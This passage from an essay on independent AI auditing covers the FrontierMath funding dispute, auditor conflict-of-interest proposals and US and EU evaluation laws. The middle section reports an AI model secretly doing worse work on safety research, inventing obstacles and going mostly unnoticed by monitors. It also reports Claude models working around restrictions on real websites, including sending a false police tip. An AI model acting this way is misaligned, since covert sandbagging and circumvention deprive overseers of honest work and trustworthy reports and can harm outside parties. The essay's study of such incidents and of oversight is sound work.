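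Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for FrontierMath, but not which one. After complaints in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

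OpenAI paid for the test, saw most of the answers, influenced when the public learned of its role, and announced its own score. None of this shows that it cheated. But outsiders can't easily check a verbal promise, and mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI had no chance to do so.

Epoch's main technical safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A set this small can reveal a large inflation of the score but not a small one. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems has less than a 1% chance of solving five or fewer of the 50, so a holdout score of 10% would be strong evidence that an original score of 25% was too high, provided the two sets are equally hard. But the same model has about a 26% chance of solving ten or fewer, so a holdout score of 20% would be only weak evidence of inflation.

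The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between that score and OpenAI's own shows why a company's result needs a repeat test under known conditions, but it isn't good evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested the previous December, and the earlier test may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

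Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access from the start. Later in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had funded a harder set of problems, and it held back 20 of them. A stricter solution is to keep the payer from seeing any questions. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

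### Bad news that the companies published themselves

AI companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*). Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

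The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The matched tasks revealed it because they gave OpenAI something to compare the poor work with. Without that comparison, the company could have learned little from a monitor that raised no alerts.

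Anthropic published unwelcome findings about its own models on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

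In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

OpenAI's report is probably the better evidence of candour, because the evidence of GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work was inside OpenAI and an outsider would have been unlikely to discover it. By contrast, the websites' owners had records of Claude's visits and might eventually have exposed them, and the press had already reported in September that OpenAI's models had interfered with government sites.

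Neither report can show what share of bad findings a company publishes. A company that finds four serious problems and publishes all four looks as open as one that finds 20 and publishes four. A third company that hardly looks for problems might find one, publish it and appear the safest. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He was impressed by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered in its August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

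An outside evaluator could test that presumption by randomly sampling the company's full log of incidents and checking how many of the serious ones the company had reported. METR already recommends that assessments examine developers' internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. But the log contains only what the company's monitors and staff noticed, so someone would also need to test for incidents they missed.

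### Rules for more independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, covering their security and internal use of AI as well as individual models. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to confidential information and take less on trust. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Labelling each audit with its level would help readers distinguish a brief review of company documents from a real investigation.

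Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors. These would stop an employee from leaving OpenAI and auditing it days later, and stop an auditor from softening a report in the hope of joining the company the next month. But a long cooling-off period could leave few qualified auditors, because the field is small and many of the people who understand these systems best have worked for a developer. Miles Brundage himself led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT.

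AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues explain that one of its rules bars people from taking part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't cover the friendships that worry Gyges. METR employees helped write the standard, which sets rules for their own profession. Their involvement brought practical expertise, but it is also a reason for someone else to enforce the standard.

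Kalkar and colleagues go furthest in separating payment from control. They consider independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. AI companies would pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a central pool. One body would license the evaluators, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid with a plan that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would compare costs only among bids that met the technical and security requirements. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement.

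The administrator would pay at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and delivery of the final report, and would not see the findings. An evaluator would not earn more for a favourable result. It would not earn more for finding extra failures either, because that could tempt it to exaggerate. Part of the pool would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. These tests would work like Gujarat's back-checks.

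Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The ban would close the loophole seen in China, where cities gave other contracts to the firms that monitored their air. A consultancy such as Accenture, which Anthropic has engaged as an evaluator, might have to choose between evaluating a company and advising it.

Another possible rule would limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. The international ethics code for accountants has such a rule for auditors of listed companies. If one client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm normally needs an outside review of the audit, and after five years it must normally resign. The rule would be hard to apply to AI evaluators. A firm that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15%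 limit, and there may not be seven that would hire it. The pool would remove the need for this limit, since no company would be the evaluator's client. But evaluators would then depend on the pool's administrator, so Kalkar and colleagues want published rules, fixed terms for the committee that assigns work, and annual audits of the fund.

The proposal's most useful idea may be to let evaluators conclude that there was "insufficient evidence". Suppose an evaluator asks a company for 100 incident records, and the company withholds the three that describe serious failures. An evaluator who can only pass or fail the company may pass it based on the other 97. With a third option, the evaluator can report that missing records prevented a judgment.

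A finding of insufficient evidence will help only if it has consequences, which Kalkar and colleagues leave to regulators and courts. If a company can release a model after such a finding but not after a failure, it still gains by withholding bad records. In Surat the pollution board solved a similar problem by assuming high emissions whenever a plant's data were missing. A regulator could likewise treat missing evidence as a failure until the company supplied it, and let the company appeal if the records don't exist.

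Such a system would take time to set up because most of the bodies it needs do not exist yet. Some of the proposal's authors have a stake in it too, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from the pool. An earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, start a similar fund. That might raise money sooner, but it would give the companies more influence over the fund than a compulsory scheme that barred them from governing it.

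### What the laws say about choosing the auditor

The table shows how four American measures treat the selection of evaluators, based on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo a check? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No body named |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
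| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, this is a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |

Of the three enacted measures, only the Illinois law makes audits compulsory. It requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but it names no authority to approve them. Unless later rules change this, each developer will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. "Financially independent" would then have to mean that, apart from its fee, the auditor has no financial tie to the developer, such as shares. The auditor would still be under pressure to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year. Illinois could reduce that pressure before 2028 by having a state agency assign auditors from an approved list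 and collect the fees.

California will approve evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them, so a developer that expects a bad result can skip the evaluation. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. A pass could be worth a great deal of money, as a methane certificate was to gas producers, which would give companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. They could still choose among evaluators, though Connecticut limits the number approved to five.

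A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This could make honest evaluators less afraid to publish criticism of a rich company. But it would also protect careless ones, so the licensing body would need to check evaluators' work.

None of these rules on payment would be enough if developers could still decide what an evaluator sees. Draft European rules would let the European Commission, when it evaluates a general-purpose model, obtain the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), inspect the systems that run it and receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). Because the Commission would have a legal right to that access, its evaluators would not have to stay on good terms with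 the company to keep it.
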